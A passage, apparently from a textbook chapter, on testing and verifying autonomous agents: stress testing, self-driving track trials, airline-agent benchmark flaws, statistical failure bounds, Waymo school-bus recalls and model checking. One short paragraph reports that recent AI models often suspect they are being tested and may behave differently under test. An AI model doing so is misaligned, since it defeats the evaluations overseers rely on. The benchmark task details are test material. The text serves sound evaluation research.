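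Falsification can also help repair a system. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, report its use on TaxiNet, which uses a neural network to taxi an aircraft. The search found that TaxiNet performed badly at certain times of day. The researchers generated a new training set of the same size that covered those times better, and the retrained system no longer had the problem.

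A search for the lowest score may return a failure that would almost never happen. *Adaptive stress testing*, which researchers first applied to aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most likely failure instead. The tester supplies a probability for each event in the environment. The search algorithm, usually reinforcement learning or tree search, receives a large penalty for a run without a failure and a smaller one for each improbable event.

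For example, suppose one flight in 20 has a long delay and one notice in 50 arrives late. If these events are independent, a failure that needs both has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A failure that needs three long delays has a probability of 1 in 8,000, so the search ranks the first failure higher. In practice the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the same ranking and avoids multiplying many tiny numbers.

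The ranking is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. If delays and late notices both become common in bad weather, they are not independent, and the true figure may be much higher than 1 in 1,000. A likely failure is also not always the most important one. Neurohr and colleagues note that unlikely combinations can have critical outcomes, and an operator may care more about a rare collision than a frequent diversion.

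### From simulation to a test track

Fremont and colleagues tested whether the failures they found in simulation also happened to a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of part of a test site in California and drove a simulated car through it using Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. The safety property required the centres of the car and a pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart, so the robustness score was the smallest distance between the centres, in metres, minus 2.5. One case with a smallest distance of 2.23 metres scored −0.27.

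They ran 1,294 simulations, drawing the three pedestrian values at random from their ranges, and about 2% violated the property. From these they chose seven cases to repeat at the site with a real car running Apollo and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. They made 23 runs:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
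| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track results matched the simulation in 62.5% of the runs of unsafe cases and 93.3% of the runs of safe ones. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. Choosing the cases by simulation was worthwhile, since setup took eight people half a day and the runs took another half day. Only 2% of cases were unsafe in simulation, so 23 cases picked at random might well have included none of them.

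The percentages are uncertain because they rest on seven cases of one manoeuvre, and repeated runs of the same case varied widely. In one case that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance on the track ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. In another, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in the first track run, a very near miss. Some of this variation came from the equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

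To measure the remaining gap, the researchers took the pedestrian's actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The simulated and real paths had similar shapes, but where they differed most, the gap was roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds. The five simulations of each run also differed from one another. Because the simulator is deterministic, this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was good enough to find useful tests but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

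The recordings also showed likely causes. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding and trying to pass, which is a planning fault, so better cameras would not fix it.

### Impossible tests and inconsistent autopilots

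Li and colleagues argue that many searches find crashes that reveal little about the vehicle under test. They cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents generated by the tool AV-Fuzzer, which attributed 151 of them to other vehicles. In another method, the other vehicles kept a constant speed whatever happened, and they were to blame for all 1,109 accidents. Li and colleagues call it *false rejection* when an autopilot fails a test that it could not have passed. The runway agent would be falsely rejected in the same way if a closure notice arrived ten seconds before touchdown.

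The opposite error, *false acceptance*, comes from tests that are too easy. For example, if a car approaches a green light fast enough to get through before it changes, both a careful driver and a reckless one will pass the test.

Their remedy is to calculate, from the car's braking and acceleration, the hardest situation it can still handle safely, and to test the autopilot in that situation. When they applied this to eight open autopilots in simulation, five passed a hard test but failed an easier one of the same kind in at least one type of scenario. These five included all four that rely on end-to-end AI. Testers usually assume that an autopilot that passes the harder test will also pass the easier one, a property the paper calls *rationality*.

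They also tested for *determinacy*, which requires an autopilot started partway through a manoeuvre to continue it as it would have if it had started at the beginning. Only one of the eight autopilots did this when braking. Apollo, for example, needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. A successful stop from 30 m/s therefore does not guarantee a successful stop from 27.5 m/s.

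Li and colleagues ask developers to design autopilots for rationality and determinacy from the start, because one test at the limit could then stand for many easier ones. Until autopilots are designed this way, they think testing cannot give strong guarantees. This seems right for the autopilots they studied, but those were open systems in simulators, and commercial ones may be more consistent.

The method's treatment of blame is less convincing as a general rule, because it assumes that everyone else obeys the traffic rules, and not all drivers do. A car that could have avoided a reckless driver but didn't has a fault worth finding. It would be better to discard a crash only when the car had no safe response, regardless of who caused the crash.

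The consistency checks are also useful outside driving. If the runway agent copes with a closure notice ten minutes before a landing, it should also cope when the same notice arrives thirty minutes before. Testers can run both cases and compare the results without deciding which alternative runway was best.

### Simulated customers for language-model agents

A conversational agent's environment includes a person who makes requests, leaves things out and argues. Hiring people for thousands of test conversations is expensive, so testers often have another language model play this person.

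The airline tasks that Palumbo and colleagues used to test their translated policy work this way. In the set-up described in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives the airline's written policy, six tools that read a database of customers, flights and reservations, and six that change it. The simulated customer has private instructions, for example to ask the agent to cancel a booking that the policy does not allow it to cancel.

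*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) sets out two conditions for success: the database must end in the right state, and the agent must have given the customer all the essential information. OpenRouter, which routes requests to models from many providers, explains on its *τ²-Bench* page how it checks them. Software runs the reference solution on a fresh copy of the database, compares the result with the agent's, and then searches the agent's messages for certain strings. The agent scores zero if it fails either check.

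In one task, the customer wants to move five business-class reservations to economy and learn the total saving. GPT-4o mini made all five changes correctly but gave the saving as $14,965 instead of $23,553, so it failed the task. In another task, the same model cancelled a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel, but correctly refused on a different attempt.

GPT-5.1 has the best score on OpenRouter's page, 80.0%, from a run on 20 November 2026. The next nine entries are within two points of it, and repeated runs of one model typically vary by about as much, so the order of the top ten is weak evidence of which model is better. In 2025, Barres and colleagues reported 56% for GPT-4.1. The two figures are not directly comparable because different models simulated the customers.

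#### When the oracle is wrong

Some of the failures in such scores are caused by errors in the test. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the airline tasks by hand in *SABER* and found errors in the answer keys that limited scores to about 70%. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel it. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent had to break the policy to pass.

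The instructions for the simulated customer were also too vague in 31 of the 50 tasks. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and the answer key accepted only one. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and tested the same models again:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
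| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first without any change to the model, so anyone who chose an agent by the original scores would have picked the wrong one.

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks simply drops the 24 tasks with known problems. The best agent there completes 83.1% of the remaining 26. Sierra, the company that maintains the tasks, incorporated corrections from outside audits into its next release, *𝜏³-Bench*. OpenRouter's data are also labeled "verified", which would explain how its scores can exceed the old limit of 70%.

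An oracle can misjudge an agent even when its answer key is correct. OpenRouter points out that an agent fails if it states the saving as "$23,552.50", because the software looks for "23553". When the right response is to refuse, an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it ignores the customer or hands every conversation to a person. The database check also covers only the final state, so catching skipped steps requires temporal formulas over the list of tool calls.

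#### When the simulated customer is wrong

Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The customer made a mistake in 47 of them, and in 13 the mistake prevented the agent from completing the task. If that rate held across the benchmark, even a flawless agent would score about 87%.

OpenRouter uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to play the customer and describes similar faults. The simulated customer may end the conversation before the agent has finished, reveal its own private instructions, or keep a stuck agent talking until the run reaches the 200-step limit and scores zero. Replacing the model that plays the customer changes every agent's score.

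The mistakes became less common when software limited what the customer could do. In a newer set of telephone-support tasks, Barres and colleagues gave the simulated customer a simulated phone. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer checks the phone instead of inventing an answer. Mistakes occurred in 16% of those conversations, and in 6% a mistake prevented success.

The same idea applies to the runway agent. A short script can report a 20-minute delay at 0740 every time, whereas a language model playing the crew might forget the report or give the wrong flight number. Testers need the language model only to test how the agent handles unclear or unusual wording. Even then, they should check that each conversation includes the delay report before counting the run as a pass or a failure.

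## What a set of passed tests shows

Even if the runway agent passes every test, and neither the oracle nor the simulated crews made a mistake, the agent may have a fault that none of the tests triggered. Statistics can give an upper bound on how often such faults cause failures, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for agents.

### The bound for tests without a failure

Let p be the probability that the agent fails a test. If p is the same for every test and no result affects another, the agent passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a perfect record unlikely. By the usual convention, testers rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

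(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the limit is about 3/n when n is large. After 100 passed tests it is 2.95%, and after 1,000 it is 0.299%. To show that the agent fails at most once in 1,000 tests, a tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

which rounds up to 2,995 tests, all passed. If one of them fails, the tester needs about 4,740 tests in total with no further failures to support the same claim. The bound also puts a number on an earlier result: a model that made no errors on Brooker's 40 misleading notices could still have a failure rate of 7.2%.

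"95% confidence" means that an agent whose true failure rate exceeds the limit would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being within the limit. The difference matters when a developer tries many versions. Suppose 20 versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, just too often to be acceptable. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A pass is therefore weak evidence if the developer reports only the version that passed.

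### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation regulators commonly require that a failure that could destroy an aircraft happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). This probability falls to 0.05 when T ≈ 3/λ, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one copy of the system roughly 340,000 years, or 1,000 copies running day and night about 340 years.

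Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded from calculations of this kind that testing cannot establish such low rates. They also considered getting round the problem by running several separately written versions of the software together. Two versions that each fail about once in 32,000 hours, a rate testers can check, would both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But that figure comes from multiplying the two rates, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. Different programmers can make the same mistake, and measuring how often the versions fail together would again take billions of hours.

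In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made similar estimates for cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do at least as well would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

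Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the smaller of RAND's two distances. That distance alone does not prove the claim about deaths, because RAND's calculation requires a record with no deaths and assumes that the cars do not change. At human rates, about three people would have died over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. At 25 miles per hour, that distance would take about 11 million hours, less than half a per cent of the 3 billion hours that the aviation target requires.

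The evidence is much stronger for common events. Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,025, a gap far too large to be chance. Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on choosing a fair group of human drivers for comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

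### Eight successes in a row

A failure rate that looks low in one test may be unacceptable over many uses. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes eight independent tasks in a row 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To complete all eight 95% of the time, it would need a 99.4% success rate on each task. If the runway agent mishandles one flight in 1,000 and schedules 500 a day, it makes at least one mistake on 39% of days.

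The calculation changes if the agent attempts the *same* task eight times. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task completes 43% of them eight times running, the lowest result that an average of 90% allows. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it completes 90% of the tasks eight times running. Testers have to repeat each task to learn which kind of agent they have. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to deploy safely, because the operator can find those tasks and send them to a person.

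### How agents break the assumptions

The bound assumes that the tests are independent, that they follow the same distribution as real use, and that the system does not change after testing.

The limit on the failure rate assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a tester runs the runway agent 100 times in each of 30 scenarios and it passes all 3,000 runs. If the agent behaves identically each time it meets a scenario, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5% rather than 0.1%. A language-model agent varies between runs, so repeats are useful, but they mostly measure its reliability in those 30 scenarios. Tests in different scenarios can also pass for the same hidden reason. For instance, every simulated crew might report delays in the same wording, which the agent happens to understand.

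Passed tests are also harder to interpret when an agent remembers earlier work. Testers usually reset the agent before each run, but a deployed agent may carry an error in its memory from one task to the next. Testing a full day of operation may therefore be better than testing single tasks, but it gives far fewer results for the same effort.

*Sampling tests from expected use.* The 33 tests in the runway suite concentrate on landings near the start and end of a closure. That is a good way to find faults, but passing them does not establish a failure rate for ordinary traffic. A search for failures does not establish one either, because it picks difficult cases on purpose. Random sampling can include too few of the rare cases that the rule covers. If 1% of flights meet a closure, a random set of 2,995 flights contains only about 30 that do, and even if the agent passes all of those, a failure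 rate of 9.5% is still possible for flights that meet a closure.

Testing each kind of situation separately is better. If the agent passes 2,995 tests drawn at random from flights affected by a closure, its failure rate on such flights is at most 0.1%. Since closures affect 1% of flights, that means at most one closure failure per 100,000 flights overall. But the tester must know the 1% figure, which may change when the agent moves to another airport or when runway repairs begin. People may also deliberately change the situations the agent meets, for example by forging notices.

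Unlike simple programs, language-model agents can suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models often do. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its passed tests do not reliably show how it behaves in use, and running more of the same tests does not help.

Strictly, passed tests are evidence only about the version tested, so the count of passed tests restarts at zero with each new version. This applies even when the only change is the repair of a fault the tests found, since the repair can introduce another fault. Agents change often. The developer may edit the instructions, the supplier may replace the language model, and somebody may add a tool. Few teams can run 2,995 new tests after every edit, so they rely on an engineering argument that most of the old evidence still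 applies. That argument can be wrong even when the edit seems to have little to do with the rule.

### The school-bus violations

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the bus driver withdraws the signals. Formally, this is a safety property triggered by the bus's signals. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past its stop arm while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. From that mileage and its discussions with the company, NHTSA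 judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo explained the fault in a recall report filed with NHTSA on 10 December (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. It had not caused this behaviour until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

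The chronology in the recall report is as follows:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo broadly deploys the 20 August release |
| 22 September | First known incident that Waymo attributes to the fault |
| October | Engineers identify the fault while studying a rise in such incidents |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected vehicles receive the fix |
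| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides to file a recall |

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, according to a 24 November email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The two numbers measure different things, since not every violation leads to a citation and some violations may have had other causes.

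The 100 million miles gave little assurance about the August release, because the cars had driven them before it. Mileage was also the wrong measure, since the rule applies only when a car meets a bus with its signals on. Even a perfect record on the earlier software would not have shown how the new predictions would interact with the old feature for priority vehicles.

Crash statistics could not reveal the fault either, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in them. Waymo's cars can be safer than human drivers by that measure and still break a rule that protects children.

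The fix did not end the violations. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, in Transport Topics, reports that a lawyer for the Austin district wrote that five of the 19 came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about software updates. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because the rollout continued until 17 November. That cannot explain an incident on 12 January 2026, described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the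 bus.

In that case the car did the right thing until a human assistant gave it wrong information. A test of the software alone could easily miss this failure, particularly if a stand-in for the assistant always answered correctly. Testing also needs to cover the assistants, what they can see on their screens and how long they have to reply.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny reported in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*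 (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when cars meet few school buses, and citations depend on somebody noticing the violation.

Temporary lane closures, which are comparable to the closed runway in the runway agent's case, have caused similar trouble for driverless cars. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to step in. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles later that month because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

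### Counting the paths through an agent

Testers can use the structure of the program to try to exercise every path through it, instead of sampling from expected use. A *path* is one possible sequence of steps from start to finish. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how many paths a rational agent has.

Such an agent has several plans for each goal, and a plan consists of actions and smaller goals. To land a flight, for example, the runway agent might have one plan that uses runway 09/27 and another that uses the other runway. If an action in the chosen plan fails, the agent usually tries another plan for the same goal, which is called *failure handling*. The goal fails only when every plan has failed.

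The smallest program in the study has three levels of goals, and each goal has two plans. Each plan on the upper two levels has two sub-goals and three actions, one before, one between and one after the sub-goals. Each plan on the lowest level is a single action. That makes 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions.

Without failure handling, a goal on the lowest level can succeed in two ways, one for each plan. A plan with two such sub-goals can succeed in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, and a goal with two such plans in 4 + 4 = 8. One level higher, a plan can succeed in 8 × 8 = 64 ways and the top goal in 64 + 64 = 128.

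With failure handling, the failed attempts count too, because a successful path may begin with one. Let s and f be the numbers of ways in which something can succeed and fail. For this program, the formulas in the paper become

- for a goal with two plans: s(goal) = 2 s(plan) + 2 f(plan) s(plan), and f(goal) = 2 f(plan)²
- for a plan with two sub-goals: s(plan) = s(goal)², and f(plan) = 1 + (f(goal) + s(goal)) (1 + s(goal))

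In the formula for s(goal), the first term counts the runs in which the chosen plan works. The second counts those in which it fails and the other plan then works. Starting from a single action, which can succeed in one way and fail in one way, the numbers grow like this:

| Part of the program | Successful paths, no failure handling | Successful paths, with failure handling | Failed paths, with failure handling |
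|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest plan (one action) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest goal | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle plan | 4 | 16 | 31 |
| Middle goal | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Top plan | 64 | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| Top goal | 128 | about 6.33 × 10¹² | about 1.82 × 10¹³ |

The number of paths grows because every way of failing can be combined with every way of recovering. At the top level, any of about 3 million ways for one plan to fail can be followed by any of about 1 million ways for the other to succeed. Running every path once, whether it succeeds or fails, would take nearly 800 years at 1,000 tests a second. A program with 363 actions, three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan has about 10¹⁰⁷ successful paths.

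Failure handling makes an agent much harder to test completely, but it also makes the agent more reliable. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how often a program of that second shape would fail if each action failed 5% of the time. The top goal would fail in 72% of runs without failure handling and in 0.81% with it.

Most of the paths are also improbable. A version of the smaller program with only two levels of goals has 2,946 paths, and only 80 of them involve at most one failed action. Random tests mostly follow the likely paths, and the bound of 3/n does not depend on how many paths exist. If a failure rate of one in 1,000 is acceptable, 2,995 well-chosen random tests can support the claim that a program with trillions of paths fails no more often than that. The number of paths becomes a serious obstacle when even a rare failure would be unacceptable.

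A path counts as "successful" if the agent achieves its goal, even if the agent behaves incorrectly. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic-control agent that successfully turns every light at a junction green. Each tested path therefore still needs an oracle to determine whether the agent behaved correctly.

### What branch coverage leaves out

A weaker criterion requires only that the tests take each branch of the program at least once, in any combination. In Winikoff (2017), *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, the program with 62 actions needs 141 tests to meet this criterion and the one with 363 actions needs 6,391, both of which are feasible. Ordinary code without exception handling needs at most one test per statement, so a program of 62 statements would need no more than 62 tests.

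Testing every branch takes fewer tests than testing every combination of branches, but it can miss faults that only appear in certain combinations. Suppose the runway agent first chooses a runway and later responds to any delay. In one test, the plan to use runway 27 works and the flight is then delayed. In another, the plan fails, the agent chooses the other runway and the flight is on time. Together the two tests cover all four branches, but neither includes a delay after a failed plan. If the failed plan left the agent believing that the flight has a slot on 27, the agent may respond to a delay by moving that old slot instead of the real one, and both tests will still pass.

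Winikoff describes branch coverage as a minimum requirement and notes reasons to prefer covering all paths in systems whose history matters, as it does for agents. A plan may work when the agent tries it first but go wrong after another plan has partly run. The school-bus fault also required a combination of the feature for priority vehicles and the new predictions.

Even testing every path would leave gaps, because a path records the steps the program took and not the values it handled. Landings at 1559 and 1600 may follow the same path through the scheduling code, so testing either one covers that path, although only the 1559 landing falls within the closure. However, many paths can leave the agent with the same beliefs and goals, so a tool that explores combinations of beliefs and goals instead of paths may have far less to cover.

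## Model checking the agent's decisions

Model checking explores an agent's states instead of following every path through the agent. A state includes everything that can affect what happens next: the agent's beliefs, goals and half-finished plans, and the current state of the environment model. The tool therefore never has to re-examine a state when another path leads to it.

### How the search works

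To check a safety property, the tool proceeds as follows:

1. Put every possible starting state on a list of states to explore, and also in a store of states already seen.
2. Take a state off the list. If it violates the property, stop and return the trace that led to it.
3. Otherwise, work out every state that could come next, allowing for each input the environment could supply.
4. Add any new states to the list and the store, and ignore the rest.
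5. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, the property holds in every reachable state.

Suppose an ordinary flight asks to land on runway 27 at 0900, and a notice closing the runway may arrive at any time before then. A faulty agent checks for notices only when it schedules the flight. From the starting state, either the notice arrives or the agent assigns runway 27, so the search has two states to explore. In the first, the agent goes on to assign the other runway, which is safe. In the second, the notice may still arrive. If it does, the agent doesn't change the plan, and the flight lands on 27 even though the agent has received the notice. The checker returns this trace: assign 27, receive the notice, land on 27.

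Now suppose the agent rechecks its plan whenever a notice arrives. Whether the notice or the scheduling comes first, the agent ends up knowing about the closure and using the other runway. Both orders lead to the same state, so the checker explores what follows it only once.

Checking every state of an agent can take far less computation than testing every input sequence. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no inputs at each step can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Over five steps that makes 1,024⁵, or about 10¹⁵, input sequences, which would take more than 35,000 years to test at 1,000 a second. But if the agent stores only six yes-or-no beliefs from one step to the next, it has at most 64 states. Trying every input in every state takes 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 steps, or about a minute at the same speed, and the result covers runs of any length.

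A liveness property needs a different search, because no single state shows that the required event will never happen. The checker looks for a loop, a run that returns to an earlier state without the event occurring in between, because the agent could repeat it forever. In a model with finitely many states, if any run violates the property, some violating run ends in such a loop.

### State explosion and abstraction

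The number of states multiplies as the model grows. If each flight can be in six different situations, ten flights have about 60 million combinations (6¹⁰), and twenty have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. This growth, called *state explosion*, is the main limit on model checking.

Engineers reduce the number of states by *abstraction*, which removes detail that the property doesn't depend on. For instance, a day has 1,440 minutes, but the runway rule depends only on whether a landing falls before, during or after the closure. A model with these three values is much smaller, but it doesn't include the exact landing time, so it has to allow a 20-minute delay either to move a landing from "before" to "during" or to leave it in "before". The checker may then report that a flight due at 0700 landed during the closure after a 20-minute delay, which is impossible. Somebody has to recognise this false alarm and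 add detail to the model. However, the abstraction doesn't hide any real violation, because every real run still has a counterpart in the model.

In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz applied the model checker Spin to ICAROUS, NASA software that coordinates the modules of an unmanned aircraft. The part that should start the flight plan after take-off never ran on its own, and the developers had added code to start it manually. Spin found a loop in which that part waited for the mission status to become "flight", but nothing in the program ever set that status. Fixing this revealed a second fault, in which the program set the flight plan repeatedly instead of once, and fixing that revealed a third.

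The final model satisfied its properties. The researchers then made the same changes in an experimental version of the real code, which passed 43 of the project's 44 integration tests. The failed test covered interactions with the traffic monitor, which the model left out, so the proof did not apply to them.

State explosion affected even this small model, which had three components and a fixed-length flight plan. Spin could verify that the aircraft reaches the last two waypoints in the right order, but it could not finish checking a longer formula covering all the waypoints. As Humphrey and Muñoz explain, an unfinished search that has found no violation doesn't establish whether the property holds. A counterexample also needs interpretation, because the mistake may be in the formula or the model instead of the agent.

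### The undeleted fuel belief

Webster and colleagues checked their aircraft agent's program directly instead of writing a separate model of it. Their tool, Agent JPF, builds on Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that runs a Java program and explores every alternative wherever the program could continue in more than one way. This approach, *program model checking*, avoids errors in translating the agent into a model, but it is slow because the tool has to execute the program.

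The agent is fairly small. Webster, Cameron and colleagues describe an earlier version with 23 plans in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*. One plan switches the aircraft to its emergency-avoid phase when an intruder alert comes on, and another restores the previous phase when the alert ends. In the later version, the agent asks its subsystems for information one at a time, which also reduces the number of states.

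After testing the agent in a flight simulator, the researchers checked it against their properties. Most held, but some failed, including one that requires the agent to delete each belief about its fuel level eventually:

□(B(fuel level is L) → ◇¬B(fuel level is L))

The agent receives a fuel reading before it taxis out, before the approach, and before it taxis to the ramp after landing. Its plans deleted only the second and third readings. With the first still in place, the agent could hold two beliefs about its fuel, one of them out of date. If it used the old reading, it might approve a route it did not have enough fuel to fly.

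The flight simulations missed this fault because every simulated flight carried enough fuel. The model checker found it in under six minutes, after exploring 28 states. The tool's log shows no backtracking, so the fault was in the first run the tool followed. The discovery therefore depended less on the exhaustive search than on the property, which concerned the agent's beliefs as well as the aircraft's flight. Checking the same property with a monitor during an ordinary simulated flight would probably have found the fault too.

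Showing that the repair worked required an exhaustive search. The researchers added one instruction to delete the old belief, and the checker verified the property in just under two hours. It found 365 new states and returned 261 times to a state it had already seen. These numbers are low, even though the checker executed about 1.7 billion instructions, because Java PathFinder stores a state only where the program can branch. The proof covers every combination of messages that the environment model can send, but it assumes that the sensors are always accurate.

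### How close the aircraft come

To check the 500-foot rule, Webster and colleagues used their detailed environment model, in which a single intruder approaches head-on and never turns. They reduced the agent to the plans it needs for avoidance. It turns right when its sensor detects the intruder and turns back once the danger has passed.

When the sensor range is fixed at 20,000 feet, this model has only one run, so checking it is little different from testing it. The researchers then varied the range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps, and the property held in all 1,001 cases.

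They also compared the model with a more realistic flight simulation of the same encounter, using the 20,000-foot range:

| Version | Minimum separation |
|---|---|
| Verification model with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Verification model with a realistic turn rate | 929 feet |
| Flight simulation | 820 feet |

In the first version of the model, the aircraft changed its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly. At the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the turn takes about 13 seconds, while the two aircraft continue to approach each other. After adding the turn rate, the researchers rechecked all the sensor ranges, and the property still held. They suggest that the remaining difference of 109 feet may come partly from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the model leaves out.

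All three distances are above 500 feet, so the error did not change the result in this encounter. But if the rule had required 1,000 feet, the first model would have satisfied it and the simulated aircraft would have broken it. With a minimum of 900 feet, even the corrected model would have given the wrong answer. A proof about a physical distance therefore needs a safety margin larger than the model's likely error. The estimate of that error here comes from one encounter at the longest sensor range, and an aircraft that detects the intruder later has less time to turn.

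The simpler environment model, in which the sensor reports only "intruder" or "no intruder", covers every encounter as the agent perceives it but cannot represent a distance of 500 feet. Covering more encounters in the detailed model requires varying more parameters. Combining the 1,001 sensor ranges with 36 intruder headings and 20 speeds would produce 720,720 cases, all still limited to one intruder flying in a straight line.

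It seems best to use the simple model to show that the agent always responds to an alert, and then the detailed model to test whether that response keeps the aircraft far enough apart in particular encounters.

### A copilot written in Soar

Other agents need translation before a model checker can be used on them. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) studied a software copilot they wrote for a small passenger aircraft that flies over cities. They used Soar, a system for building agents from "if-then" rules. In one scenario, tall buildings make the satellite position unreliable, so the copilot warns the pilot and suggests another sensor. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, so the copilot proposes other landing sites. The pilot makes the final decision in both.

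The researchers first verified a model of the pilot and copilot together. One property requires that the copilot not switch to another sensor if the pilot rejects a warning about the one in use. The model assumes that the pilot answers every warning, so the results don't apply to a pilot who is too busy to respond.

They then wrote a program that translates the Soar rules into the language of nuXmv, a model checker that can handle integers and real numbers. nuXmv is a *symbolic* checker, which means it represents whole sets of states with formulas. For example, "throttle below 0.9" describes infinitely many values, which the checker can reason about together. The team ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the landing scenario, with up to 140 execution steps per query.

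The project found nine errors:

| Source of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The copilot's rules | 5 | The rules covered throttle settings above and below 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, which let the throttle exceed its maximum |
| The translation | 2 | The translator treated some variables with fractional values as integers |
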